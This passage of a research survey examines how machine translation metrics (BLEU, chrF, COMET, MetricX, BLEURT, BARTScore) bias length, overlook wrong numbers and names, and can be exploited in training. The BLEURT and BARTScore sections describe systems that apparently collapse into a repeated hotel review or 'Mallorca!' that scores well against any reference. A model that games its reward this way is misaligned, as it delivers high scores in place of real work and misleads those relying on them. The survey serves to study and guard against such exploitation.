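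| Score used in PRO | NIST data | Talks | Talks, tuning and test sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| Unsmoothed BLEU | 0.987 (+0.13) | 0.970 (+0.12) | 0.953 (+0.04) |
| BLEU+1, reference length plus one | 0.988 (+0.20) | 0.987 (+0.04) | 0.991 (+0.65) |
| BLEU+1 with a bonus for long output | 0.992 (+0.36) | 1.024 (−0.71) | 1.033 (−0.05) |
| BLEU over a running collection of sentences | 1.000 (+0.14) | 1.000 (−0.14) | 1.000 (+0.29) |

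Translations from systems tuned with PRO on BLEU+1 were 2 to 5 percent too short. Scoring each candidate together with a running collection of other sentences, so that the score again depends on total length, as BLEU does, eliminated the shortfall. When Nakov and colleagues made MIRA, a tuning algorithm that normally produces the right length, optimize BLEU+1, its outputs were 1 to 3 percent too short. Most of the bias therefore comes from the objective. Some probably comes from how PRO chooses pairs, because MIRA's outputs never became quite as short as PRO's.

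The bonus for long output helped on the NIST data but made translations of the talks too long. Combining it with two further changes produced extremely long translations and lowered BLEU by seven points on the NIST data. Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) note in a poster on follow-up work that PRO is also prone to producing pathologically long translations. Nakov and colleagues advise trying several fixes and keeping the one that brings the length ratio on the tuning set closest to 1.

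The conflict here is entirely between two versions of BLEU. On the first set of talks, the system tuned on BLEU+1 had a higher average sentence-level score on its tuning data than the version with the running collection (32.03 against 31.50), so the optimization achieved its objective. The study had no human ratings, so it does not show whether readers would notice a translation 4 percent too short.

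### Why guessing pays under chrF

chrF has no brevity penalty. Recall alone discourages short output, and with β = 2 it does so strongly. Suppose the reference contains 100 character sequences, and compare three outputs:

| Output | Sequences | Matches | Precision | Recall | chrF, β = 1 | chrF, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as the reference | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
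| Longer | 140 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Shorter | 71 | 50 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

When precision and recall have equal weight, the scores of both the longer and the shorter output drop slightly. With β = 2, the longer output clearly scores highest, although only 10 of its 40 additional sequences match the reference.

How likely does a piece of text have to be right before it is worth adding? Write *r* for the number of sequences in the reference, *c* for the number in the output and *m* for the number of matches, so that precision is *m*/*c* and recall is *m*/*r*. The F-score then simplifies to

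$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,m}{\beta^2 r + c}$$

which is the form that *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) uses for classifiers. Adding one sequence that matches with probability *p* raises *c* by one and *m* by *p* on average. The expected score goes up if

$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)(m+p)}{\beta^2 r+c+1} > F$$

Multiplying out, and using the fact that (1+β²)*m* equals *F*(β²*r*+*c*), leaves

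$$p > \frac{F}{1+\beta^2}$$

At a score of 0.6, the threshold is 0.30 for β = 1 and 0.12 for β = 2. The additional text in the table was right 25 percent of the time, which is between the two thresholds, so it lowered the score for β = 1 and raised it for β = 2. A system optimized for chrF with β = 2 can therefore raise its score by including content that is probably wrong.

For β = 1, the result is known from classification. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that a classifier with accurate probabilities maximizes F1 by predicting a label whenever its probability reaches half the best achievable F1. This threshold falls with the best achievable F1, so the weakest systems have the most to gain from guessing. They also showed that a classifier with no information does best by predicting every label for every example.

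The calculation illustrates the incentive, but 0.12 is not a measured property of chrF. It assumes that the reference has a fixed length and that each added sequence matches or fails to match independently. Real chrF averages precision and recall over six sequence lengths, and inserting a word adds several overlapping sequences while breaking up others. These details would move the threshold, but a heavier weight on recall would still tend to lower it.

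Under BLEU, the brevity penalty no longer applies once an output is as long as its reference. Adding another word then raises the expected word precision only if the word's chance of matching the reference exceeds the current precision. At a precision of 0.6, for example, the word needs more than a 60% chance of matching.

Developers still train on these scores. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026), on legal texts, uses chrF directly as the translation reward because it already lies between 0 and 1. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, began with the average of BLEU and chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. Pairing chrF with BLEU should reduce the incentive to add words on a guess, since BLEU penalizes superfluous words more heavily. The paper's final reward gives chrF++ and MetricX equal weight, without the penalty for overlong outputs that some reinforcement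 learning recipes include.

### Length and word choice in MBR decoding

MBR decoding shows the same pressures without any training. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) drew 100 samples per sentence from ordinary neural systems, chose among them with different utility metrics, and measured the average output length in tokens.

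| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Single random sample | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, corrected for length | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 11.54 | 14.45 | 8.17 | 19.59 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 1 | 11.48 | 14.16 | 8.18 | 19.40 |
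| MBR with chrF, β = 2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 3 | 13.01 | 16.92 | 8.45 | 21.93 |

Translation length rises with β in every column, with the model and sampling procedure unchanged. For German–French, it rises from 11 percent below the reference length to 9 percent above. BLEU gives translations that are slightly too short. Belarusian–Russian, which has very short sentences, is a partial exception, since its translations are still shorter than the reference at β = 2.

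Müller and Sennrich tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair of samples in both directions and taking the harmonic mean. For chrF this gave exactly the lengths of β = 1, whatever β they started from. Swapping the two texts swaps precision and recall, and the weights cancel:

$$\frac{1}{F_\beta(P,R)}+\frac{1}{F_\beta(R,P)} = \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{R}$$

The symmetric version is chrF with β = 1, and its outputs are 3 to 9 percent too short. A plausible reason is that a threshold of half the score still excludes content that appears in only a few samples.

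Each evaluation metric gave its highest scores when the utility was a similar metric. For example, using chrF with β = 2 as the utility gave the best results on that same metric. Popović had found that this setting agreed best with human rankings, but Müller and Sennrich point out that it need not be the best setting for a utility. The human rankings covered systems that had not been optimized to exploit the recall weighting.

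Word choice is biased as well. Beam search uses common words too often and rare words too seldom, while random samples get both about right. MBR decoding falls in between, even though it chooses from those same samples, because a rare word appears in few of them and a candidate that contains it therefore has few matches for that word. Müller and Sennrich see a trade-off, since single samples have the most faithful word frequencies but the worst translation quality.

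One benefit of MBR's preference for candidates that resemble the others is protection against copied noise, meaning training pairs whose "translation" is just the source sentence. When about 10 percent of the training pairs were copies, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the MBR outputs. A copy can be the most probable output and still look nothing like the other samples. For Arabic–German, MBR scored more than 10 BLEU points higher than beam search when copies made up 5 to 25 percent of the data. Müller and Sennrich concede that the setting is artificial, because such copies are easy to filter out.

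The gain under domain shift is smaller. A German–English system trained on medical text was tested on computing, law, the Koran and subtitles. MBR scored higher than beam search in two of the four domains and produced fewer hallucinations, defined as outputs with almost no overlap with the reference. The comparison used chrF with β = 1, which was also the utility metric, so some of the advantage may be metric bias. On text from the training domain, MBR scored close to beam search but no higher, even with this possible bias in its favor.

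### Length bias in learned metrics

A learned metric has no β to inspect, so researchers have to test how length affects its scores. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested reference-free metrics on professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages, joining from one up to five consecutive passages from the same document. The text stayed free of errors as it grew, but its score fell on every metric. On a 100-point scale where one minor error lowers the score by 4 points, scores fell by 4 to 8 points with the reference-free version of MetricX-24, depending on the language, and by 1.5 to 5.6 with CometKiwi, a reference-free relative of COMET. Giving MetricX a reference reduced the effect but did not remove it.

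This bias matters most when a developer compares translations of different texts, for instance to filter training data, and less in MBR decoding or reward training, where the candidates translate the same source. For the same-source case, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,759 pairs of translations, each with a shorter and a longer version of the same passage that two professional annotators had independently judged equal in quality. An unbiased metric would score the shorter one higher half the time.

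| Metric | Prefers the shorter, from English | Prefers the shorter, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24, reference-free | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to mark errors | 40.6% | 42.2% |

With roughly 900 pairs in each direction, the standard error is about 1.7 points. MetricX is clearly biased toward short output when scoring translations from English, as is CometKiwi when scoring translations into English. Gemini is clearly biased toward long output. The other four figures are within about two standard errors of 50, and two smaller language models were close to neutral. Zhang and colleagues did not optimize a system on any of these metrics. A 56-to-44 preference between equally good translations is mild, but a training run applies it many thousands of times.

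MetricX's penalty on long passages has been traced to its training data, in which long texts without errors are rare. Larger versions of the model were no less biased. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying by length, reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments and changed agreement with human ratings by less than 1.5 points.

Language models used as judges also overlook errors in long texts. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, had three commercial models from 2024 mark errors in segments of about 100 tokens, in whole documents of about 500, and in groups of five documents. The models found fewer errors in a document than in its segments combined, and two of the three also ranked translation systems less accurately. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' result, because a judge's total deduction can grow with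 the length of a text and still be smaller than the sum of its deductions for the separate segments. Showing the judge the whole document but asking about one sentence at a time largely solved the problem. That method can't penalize the omission of an entire sentence, however, so Domhan and Zhu prefer fine-tuning the judge on texts of varying length where possible.

A learned metric can also miss added content. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Chinese translation of a sentence about gymnastics safety ends with an invented clause about athletes concentrating on training and competition. Reference-free MetricX gave it −2.05 on a scale from −25 to 0, about the penalty for two minor errors. To discourage both additions and omissions in training, Liu and colleagues match output words with source words of similar meaning. They compute the share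 of output words and the share of source words that have a match, combine the two shares in an F-score with β = 1, and add 20 times the result to the MetricX reward. Because the two shares are weighted equally, adding a word still raises this term on average if the word's chance of finding a match is more than half the current F-score.

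## Wrong numbers and names chosen by COMET

Amrhein and Sennrich showed that COMET penalizes wrong numbers and names too lightly. They used MBR decoding to select the translations that COMET rated highest, then looked for errors in them. A wrong year may differ from the right one by a single digit, but it can mislead a reader as badly as an invented clause.

### Searching for errors with MBR decoding

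They trained a German–English and an English–German system on about 5.6 million sentence pairs and drew 100 samples for each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction. The samples served as both candidates and pseudo-references. Only the utility metric varied, and it was BLEU, chrF++ or one of two versions of COMET. The DA version, wmt20-comet-da, was trained on Direct Assessment ratings, and the MQM version, wmt21-comet-mqm, was trained on MQM scores.

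Beam search seldom gets a number wrong, so its output rarely exposes this weakness. Random samples contain more mistakes, and when MBR decoding picks the one that COMET scores highest, the mistakes that survive can be those that COMET penalizes only lightly.

One German sentence reports that a musician named Green left his band in 1970, three years after it was formed. With chrF++ as the utility metric, the output was "Already three years after the foundation, Green left the band in 1970". With COMET it was "Three years after the creation, Green left the band in 1980", which reads more smoothly but has the wrong year. In another sentence, the output misspelled the name of Algeria's president, Tebboune, as "Tebboene". Amrhein and Sennrich saw several such cases in which most of the samples had the right number or name, so frequency among the samples does not explain these errors.

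To count them, Amrhein and Sennrich used a script to compare the numbers in each output with those in the source. Some mismatches were legitimate, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so they checked the flagged numbers by hand. They compared names with the reference only automatically, and only the names of people. The last four columns below are F-scores that weight precision and recall equally.

| Decoding | Genuine number errors | Numbers, into English | Numbers, into German | Names, into English | Names, into German |
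|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with wmt20-comet-da | 7.2% | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with wmt21-comet-mqm | 16.6% | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

The name scores are all low because the script is crude. Even a second human translation scored only 73.7 into English and 77.7 into German. The evidence is also less consistent for names than for numbers, since the DA version did no worse than BLEU into English.

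### The role of pseudo-references

To see how much the pseudo-references mattered, Amrhein and Sennrich also used each metric to choose the sample closest to two human references.

For the MQM version it mattered a great deal. Its number score rose from 82.4 to 91.4 into English, almost level with chrF++ at 91.9, and from 77.1 to 86.0 into German, where chrF++ reached 93.6. The pseudo-references therefore caused nearly all of the gap into English and about half of the gap into German. The figure of 16.6 percent reflects the metric's behavior in MBR decoding more than in ordinary evaluation.

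The DA version hardly changed, scoring 90.8 and 88.8 with real references. Its smaller weakness needs another explanation.

### How much a wrong digit costs

Amrhein and Sennrich measured how much different errors lower a COMET score, which counting errors in the chosen translations does not show. They took a human translation, changed one thing in it, and scored both versions against the same 100 samples. The drop in the average score measures the metric's *sensitivity* to the change. They added, deleted or replaced a digit in a number or a letter in a name, or replaced the whole number or name with another. They made the same changes to ordinary nouns for comparison.

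They also repeated the test using the two human translations instead of the samples, and this time they damaged the beam search output. The drops below are for the DA version, averaged over both directions.

| Change | Drop against 100 samples | Drop against two human translations |
|---|---|---|
| Number altered | 0.037 | 0.068 |
| Name altered | 0.068 | 0.123 |
| Ordinary noun altered | 0.232 | 0.360 |
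| Source copied without translation | 1.021 | 0.911 |
| Unrelated sentence | 1.419 | 1.981 |

The last two rows are controls, and they show that COMET penalizes gross failures heavily. With good references, the penalty for a wrong number is larger, but the penalty for an altered noun is still more than five times as large. Poor pseudo-references therefore can't be the only reason COMET penalizes wrong numbers so lightly.

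The comparison with nouns is slightly unfair, because changing a letter in a noun usually produces a misspelling, while changing a digit produces another valid number. Replacing the whole noun or number avoids this problem, and the gap remains. A different noun lowered the COMET score by 0.320 for translations into English and 0.347 for translations into German, while a different number lowered it by 0.064 and 0.040, respectively.

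In contrast, BLEU drops more on average for altered numbers (1.69) and names (1.70) than for altered nouns (1.05). A noun often has several acceptable translations, so many of the samples don't contain the one being altered, and changing it loses no match with them. Nearly all the samples that mention a year mention the same one, so changing it loses more matches.

In another control, replacing the reference with a second professional translation moved the COMET score by 0.111 on average, up or down, although both translations were good. This is three times the drop caused by altering a number, so a candidate with the wrong year can easily outscore one with the right year if its wording scores slightly higher.

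COMET's tiny penalty for wrong numbers also explains why an earlier test at WMT 2021 had found little wrong. In that test, COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above a copy of it with swapped numbers. A tiny penalty is enough to rank two texts correctly when they differ only in a number, but not when COMET chooses among 100 samples that differ in many ways.

### Retraining the metric

If COMET had simply seen too few wrong numbers in training, more examples should help. Amrhein and Sennrich took German–English and English–German outputs from COMET's training data, put an error in a number or name in each, and lowered the human rating by a fixed penalty. They added about 61,000 of these synthetic examples to some 640,000 real ones and trained three new versions of the DA metric, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 standard deviations of the ratings.

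| Metric | Drop for a number | Drop for a name | Drop for a noun | Change in correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 | |
| Penalty 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 | +0.002 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 | −0.001 |
| Penalty 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 | +0.006 |

The correlations are between system scores and human ratings, averaged over 18 language pairs. With the largest penalty, changing numbers and names lowered the score slightly more on average than changing nouns, but some changes still lowered it less than the same change to a noun. Replacing one digit with another, as in the 1980 example, lowered the score by 0.305 for translation into English and 0.264 into German, while replacing a letter in a noun lowered it by 0.394 and 0.351. Swapping a whole name, which the synthetic examples did not include, lowered it by 0.267 and 0.271,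 compared with 0.320 and 0.370 for a whole noun.

The decoded translations improved less than the sensitivity figures would suggest. The number score rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English, which is better than with chrF++ but worse than with BLEU. Into German, it rose from 89.1 to 90.2. Name scores improved too, but into German the number and name scores both remained lower than with either of these count-based metrics.

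As a side effect, the penalty for copying the source untranslated fell from 0.593 to 0.306 for translation into English and from 1.449 to 0.852 for translation into German. A copy preserves every digit and most names exactly, so a metric that has learned to reward matching numbers may penalize it less.

The gap between nouns and the other two categories, numbers and names, was smallest when synthetic examples made up 10 percent of the training data. Adding more didn't help, and it left fewer undamaged examples to contrast them with. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers, and different rare names, so similarly that later training can't easily separate them.

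### Good rankings with a blind spot

The repaired metric was ten times as sensitive to numbers as the original, but its agreement with human ratings barely changed (last column of the retraining table). Someone choosing between the two metrics by their agreement with human ratings would have had almost no reason to prefer the repaired one.

If one system gets a number wrong in 5 percent more of its sentences than another does, its average COMET score falls by about 0.002, at 0.037 per error. By comparison, the average scores of two professional translations of the same test set differed by 0.014 in one direction and 0.022 in the other. Number errors therefore barely change a system's average unless they are very common, and a metric can rank systems well while being almost insensitive to them.

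Optimization removes this protection, because it compares translations of the same sentence and rewards whatever differences raise the metric's score. Training on COMET should have a similar weakness. If two sampled translations differ only in the year, they get nearly the same reward, so the update does little to make the right year more probable than the wrong one. Amrhein and Sennrich ran no such training, but they cite minimum risk training as a reason to fix the metric.

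They also concede that the flaw may do less harm when people use COMET only to evaluate beam search output, which contains few of these errors. Their study covers one metric family and one language pair, and its translation systems were not state of the art even in 2022.

### Names in newer metrics

A *challenge set* tests a metric on examples built around known types of error. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) introduced one that covers 68 types of accuracy error. Each example pairs a good translation with an incorrect one. When *ACES* (2023) reported on its use at WMT, the set had 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs.

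Challenge sets have since moved toward other subjects. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman et al., 2025) describes four new ones, none of which targets numbers or names. They cover fluent text that drifts away from the source, gender bias, low-quality and unusual outputs, and African languages.

*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on names. It kept the system's output fixed and damaged the reference, for translation from English into German, Chinese and Korean. A language model either replaced names in the reference with other names of the same kind or reversed a statement by adding or removing a negation. This damage should lower the score, and the table gives the share of segments in which it raised the score instead. BERTScore compares word vectors from a language model, and xCOMET is a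 larger successor to COMET that also marks errors.

| Metric | Names swapped | Names swapped, lowest level | Negation added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 98% | 100% | 6% |
| BERTScore | 95% | 98% | 5% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 27% | 38% | 7% |
| MetricX-24-XXL | 23% | 30% | 4% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that swapped names are a blind spot common to every metric, and that the smallest swaps are the hardest to detect. The chrF result casts doubt on the size of the effect, because the swapped references raised chrF by 43 points on average, while a changed name can remove character matches but hardly ever adds any. The general wording of the swapped references must have been much closer to the outputs than that of the clean ones. If so, the closer wording raised the learned metrics' scores while the wrong name lowered them, and the wording had the larger effect in about a quarter of segments.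 That is compatible with Amrhein and Sennrich's findings, but it doesn't measure the effect of a name by itself.

The 2025 translation task at SemEval, a yearly set of language-processing competitions, focused on names. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) grouped English–Korean test sentences by how well known the names in them were. COMET stayed between 0.83 and 0.84 in every group, and BLEU stayed between 0.24 and 0.27. According to the paper, both metrics missed problems with names because a name makes up only a small part of a sentence.

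### Other changes of meaning

In *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built 1,031 pairs of translations that differ by one error. All the metrics they tested, including COMET, xCOMET, MetricX-24 and prompted GPT models, scored the original translation above an unrelated or shuffled one. None reliably penalized a wrong tense or title, such as "king" for "duke". MetricX-24 was the best overall and reacted strongly to swapped pronouns.

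"Reliably" is relative here, as in the comparison with nouns. Quinjica and colleagues standardized the score changes within each metric, which normally means subtracting that metric's average change. A negative result then shows that an error lowered the score less than the average edit did, though the metric may still have scored the wrong version lower.

Learned metrics can also penalize harmless edits more than harmful ones. *AskQE* (2025) reports average error scores from reference-free MetricX for translations with deliberate changes. In English–Spanish, altering the meaning scored 6.5, by far the worst, but replacing a word with a synonym scored 3.3, worse than the 2.5 for adding information that seriously changed the message. The synonym also scored worse than the harmful addition in English–French, but not in English–Hindi. *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics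 with Adversarial Attacks* (Huang and Baldwin, 2023) found that BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tend to penalize artificially damaged sentences more than people do. Learned metrics can therefore be too harsh on odd wording and too mild on fluent sentences that state the wrong fact.

Idioms and slang produce many such sentences, because a literal translation can be fluent. In *Evaluating LLMs on Chinese Idiom Translation* (2025), reference-free MetricX-24 scored the correct translation above a deliberately damaged one about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The true figure may be higher, because some of the damaged translations did not contain the intended error. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) studied social media posts and found that 29 percent of the validation samples had a high xCOMET score and a very low human one. Cultural errors occurred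 in 47 percent of these samples, compared with 26 percent of the full dataset. Manual checks in *Omnilingual MT* also found that metrics favor literal translations and misjudge which words in a sentence matter most.

In *Hy-MT3* (2026), evaluators based on large language models clearly outperformed chrF, COMET and xCOMET at ranking systems on WMT data from 2026. The best evaluator scored 0.924 out of 1 for agreement with people on which system is better. Finding the errors in a translation is much harder. In the 2025 competition, Lavie and colleagues compared the passages that automatic evaluators marked as wrong with those marked by a human annotator. The best evaluator had an average F-score of 13, while a second human annotator had 47. For 2026, WMT (2026) added a task that asks only whether a translation is free of errors, so one wrong digit should be enough to fail a translation.

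### Combining scores and checking names separately

Amrhein and colleagues recommend combining metrics with different strengths and giving the source more weight. Kim and colleagues tried to fix the name problem by pairing each learned metric with its reference-free counterpart. Averaging the two scores could not help, because the reference-free score is the same whether or not the reference is damaged. Taking the lower score reduced xCOMET's failures from 38 to 21 percent, but mostly by discarding the score that used the reference. The gap between the two scores identified swapped names no better than chance. Because the paired metrics are closely related, these results are a weak test of the advice to combine metrics with different strengths.

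Counting the names separately is a more direct approach. The organizers of the SemEval contest calculated M-ETA, the share of names translated correctly according to a prepared list, and combined it with COMET:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2\cdot\text{COMET}\cdot\text{M-ETA}}{\text{COMET}+\text{M-ETA}}$$

A system with a COMET score of 0.9 that translates 30 percent of names correctly gets a combined score of 0.45. Translating 80 percent correctly raises the combined score to 0.85 at the same COMET score. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) reports three approaches with similar COMET scores. The two that used Gemini, a Google language model, translated names better. Scoring names this way requires a list of accepted translations for each name, so it is practical for a prepared test set but harder to use as a reward on ordinary text.

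## Training on BLEURT and BARTScore: one output for unrelated sources

Training on BLEURT can make a system produce translations unrelated to their sources. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned an English–German system to raise its BLEURT score and then ran it on 3,003 news sentences. For 689 of them, it produced the same German text, which praises a hotel's location and staff, then repeats the praise for both. The text includes *hilfehilfsbereit*, a stuttered form of the word for "helpful". For another 386 sentences, the output differed from this text only in one capital letter. Together, the two versions account for more than a third of the test set.

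### Six metrics in six directions

Yan and colleagues compared metrics by what a system learns from them, without collecting human ratings. They trained ordinary neural systems to translate between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They fine-tuned copies of each system with minimum risk training, using one metric at a time and 12 candidates per sentence from beam search. They kept the version from each run that scored highest on the metric it was trained on, so the results show what a developer would get by trusting that metric completely.

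The metrics were BLEU, BERTScore, BLEURT, COMET, UniTE and BARTScore. UniTE, like COMET, is a learned metric built on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa. BARTScore scores a translation by the probability that BART, a model that generates one text from another, assigns to it. It is not trained on human ratings.

The table shows how much each score changed, as a percentage of its value before fine-tuning. COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100 percent.

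| Direction | BLEURT training: BLEURT | BLEURT training: BLEU | BLEURT training: COMET | BARTScore training: BARTScore | BARTScore training: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | +92.2% | −100% |
| English–Chinese | +29.0% | −96.8% | −349% | +88.9% | −100% |
| English–Finnish | +2.2% | −51.2% | −8.0% | +83.1% | −100% |
| German–English | +0.4% | −1.3% | +2.6% | +39.0% | −99.7% |
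| Chinese–English | +1.7% | −7.1% | +12.0% | +37.3% | −98.0% |
| Finnish–English | +0.3% | −3.7% | +1.0% | +1.2% | −7.9% |

Training on BLEURT made two of the three systems that translate out of English unusable and halved the BLEU score of the third, English–Finnish. The three systems that translate into English remained usable. Training on BARTScore made every system unusable except Finnish–English. The German–English system often produced only "Mallorca!" repeated a dozen times or more. Its two most frequent outputs were both of this kind and appeared 141 and 137 times.

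### How one output can score well against any reference

Yan and colleagues scored the hotel text against references unrelated to hotels. BLEURT gave it 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against the single letter "a", and 0.83 against a sentence wishing someone sunshine. They call such an output a *universal adversarial translation*.

BLEU has no universal translations, because no text shares its words with every reference. BLEURT is a neural network that scores a pair of texts, and its training constrains the score only for the kinds of pairs in the training data. The human-rated pairs mostly contain output from working translation systems, and the artificial pairs that Sellam and colleagues made for the original BLEURT each match a sentence with an altered copy of itself. The network therefore gets little training in giving a low score to a fluent text on a different subject from the reference.

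The same gap exists in other learned metrics. *MetricX-24* (Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested versions of Google's metric on pairs of a real translation and an unrelated but fluent sentence. A version trained only on human ratings scored the real translation higher in 81 percent of pairs.

Write *f*(*r*, *y*) for the score of output *y* against reference *r*. A system that ignores its source and always produces the same output *y*° gets a higher average score than a system that translates if

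$$\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[f(r,y^{\circ})\right] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,r)}\left[f(r,y_x)\right]$$

where *y*ₓ is the second system's translation of source *x*. Under BLEU the left side is close to zero. Under BLEURT the hotel text scores about 0.85 or more on two of the three examples. If the fine-tuned system averaged about 0.85, the 15 percent gain means that its original translations averaged about 0.74, and praising the hotel was the better policy.

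Minimum risk training can reinforce such a text only once something like it appears among the candidates. Its probability then rises for that source and, because all sources share the model's parameters, probably for others too. Raising the score with real translations requires different changes for different sentences, but the hotel text raises it for all of them. This would explain why a rare error can take over late in training. He, Wang and colleagues (2024) observed that pattern in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, using a reference-free version of COMET as the reward. Some gross errors stayed rare through the early and middle stages and then surged.

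### Frequent sentences and the design of the metric

Yan and colleagues propose one cause for BLEURT's failure and another for BARTScore's.

They trace the hotel text to the English–German training data, which contains many hotel reviews. Many of these include the sentence "The room was clean and comfortable" or a close variant. A system can easily produce a frequent pattern whatever the source. They suspect that BLEURT doesn't penalize the pattern because its own training data comes from similar corpora, and because its artificial examples may amplify the bias.

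Yan and colleagues did not remove the reviews and retrain, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Results in the other directions suggest that the reviews explain which text the system settled on better than they explain why it collapsed. The German–English system did not collapse under BLEURT even though it trained on the same reviews, and the English–Chinese system collapsed after training on a different corpus. The paper does not explain why BLEURT failed only in the directions out of English. BLEURT may have had more ratings of English output to learn from.

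They attribute the BARTScore result to the metric's design. A metric based on probabilities favors predictable text, and repetition is very predictable. Suppose BART gives the first "Mallorca!" a log-probability of −10 and each later one −0.1. A single "Mallorca!" then scores −10, but twenty in a row average about −0.6, which could beat an accurate translation with varied wording.

The sizes of the gains fit this account. For translation out of English, Yan and colleagues used only the probability of the output given the source, and training brought the score 83 to 92 percent of the way to its maximum of zero. Into English, they combined the probability of the output given the reference with that of the reference given the output. Repetition should mainly raise the probability of the output given the reference, and the two systems that collapsed gained under 40 percent. When Yan and colleagues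 trained only on the probability of the reference given the output, they found a different flaw. The system could add a certain suffix to a correct translation without lowering its score.

### Agreement among related metrics

Training on COMET, UniTE or BERTScore did not lead to a collapse in any translation direction. The next table shows the percentage changes for English–German, using the version of UniTE that compares the output only with the reference.

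| Metric in training | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7 | +0.7 | +0.7 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
| BLEURT | −100 | −107 | +15.0 | −435 | −423 |
| COMET | −14.8 | −3.0 | +1.7 | +13.4 | +10.9 |
| UniTE | −31.7 | −11.5 | −0.4 | +2.7 | +19.1 |

Training on COMET raised COMET by 13 percent and lowered BLEU by 15 percent, about four points from a starting score of 28.4. BLEU also fell in the other five translation directions, by 3 to 12 percent. Yan and colleagues suggest that the system was learning to match the meaning of the reference in different words. That is possible, since BLEU also fell when MBR decoding improved translations in Freitag and colleagues' study. But more wrong numbers and names would also lower BLEU, while barely affecting COMET. Only human ratings could distinguish between the two explanations.

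COMET's resistance to collapse is easier to understand. As Amrhein and Sennrich showed for another version of the metric, it penalizes unrelated sentences heavily.

UniTE's rise of 11 percent during COMET training is weak evidence that the translations improved, because both metrics encode sentences with XLM-RoBERTa. If that model represents two sentences with different meanings in nearly the same way, both metrics will have trouble distinguishing them, and an output that exploits this will raise both scores. BLEURT, which is built on a different language model, rose by less than 2 percent. For translation into English, Yan and colleagues found that metrics with the same underlying model moved together more closely than others did. Metrics with different underlying models are still only partly independent, because learned metrics are trained on many of the same human ratings.

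He et al. fine-tuned a multilingual system on reference-free COMET and evaluated it on four translation directions with little training data. The average score on ordinary COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6, but BLEURT fell from 59.4 to 41.4, and many of the outputs were in the wrong language.

Disagreement between related metrics is more informative. Yan and colleagues list both BERTScore and BLEURT as using BERT, but BERTScore dropped below zero on the hotel text. They acknowledge that their method can't reveal a flaw that all the metrics share.

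### Keeping the likelihood loss or adding a second metric

Yan and colleagues tried two ways of stopping the English–German collapse. One is to keep training on the reference translations while training on BLEURT:

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{likelihood}}$$

The likelihood term makes each word of the reference more probable, so a system that ignores the source is penalized at every word. As the term's share grew, the decline in the other metrics disappeared. The best results came with λ at 0.4 or 0.6, where BLEU and BERTScore held steady and the learned metrics rose. Google's researchers had kept a likelihood term for stability in 2016.

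Stopping early would also have avoided the collapse. Before the collapse, training on BLEURT alone had raised BLEURT, COMET and UniTE more than the mixed loss did, though BLEU and BERTScore had already started to fall.

The other remedy is to use two metrics as the reward. Adding BERTScore to BLEURT preserved the word-level scores and raised the COMET and UniTE scores. Combining BLEURT with COMET raised the COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5 percent, or about seven points, slightly more than training on COMET alone. However, neither metric is an independent check on this gain, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE is closely related to it.

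To check that the repeated outputs had gone, Yan and colleagues computed the entropy of the outputs on the test set:

$$H = -\sum_{y} q(y)\log_2 q(y)$$

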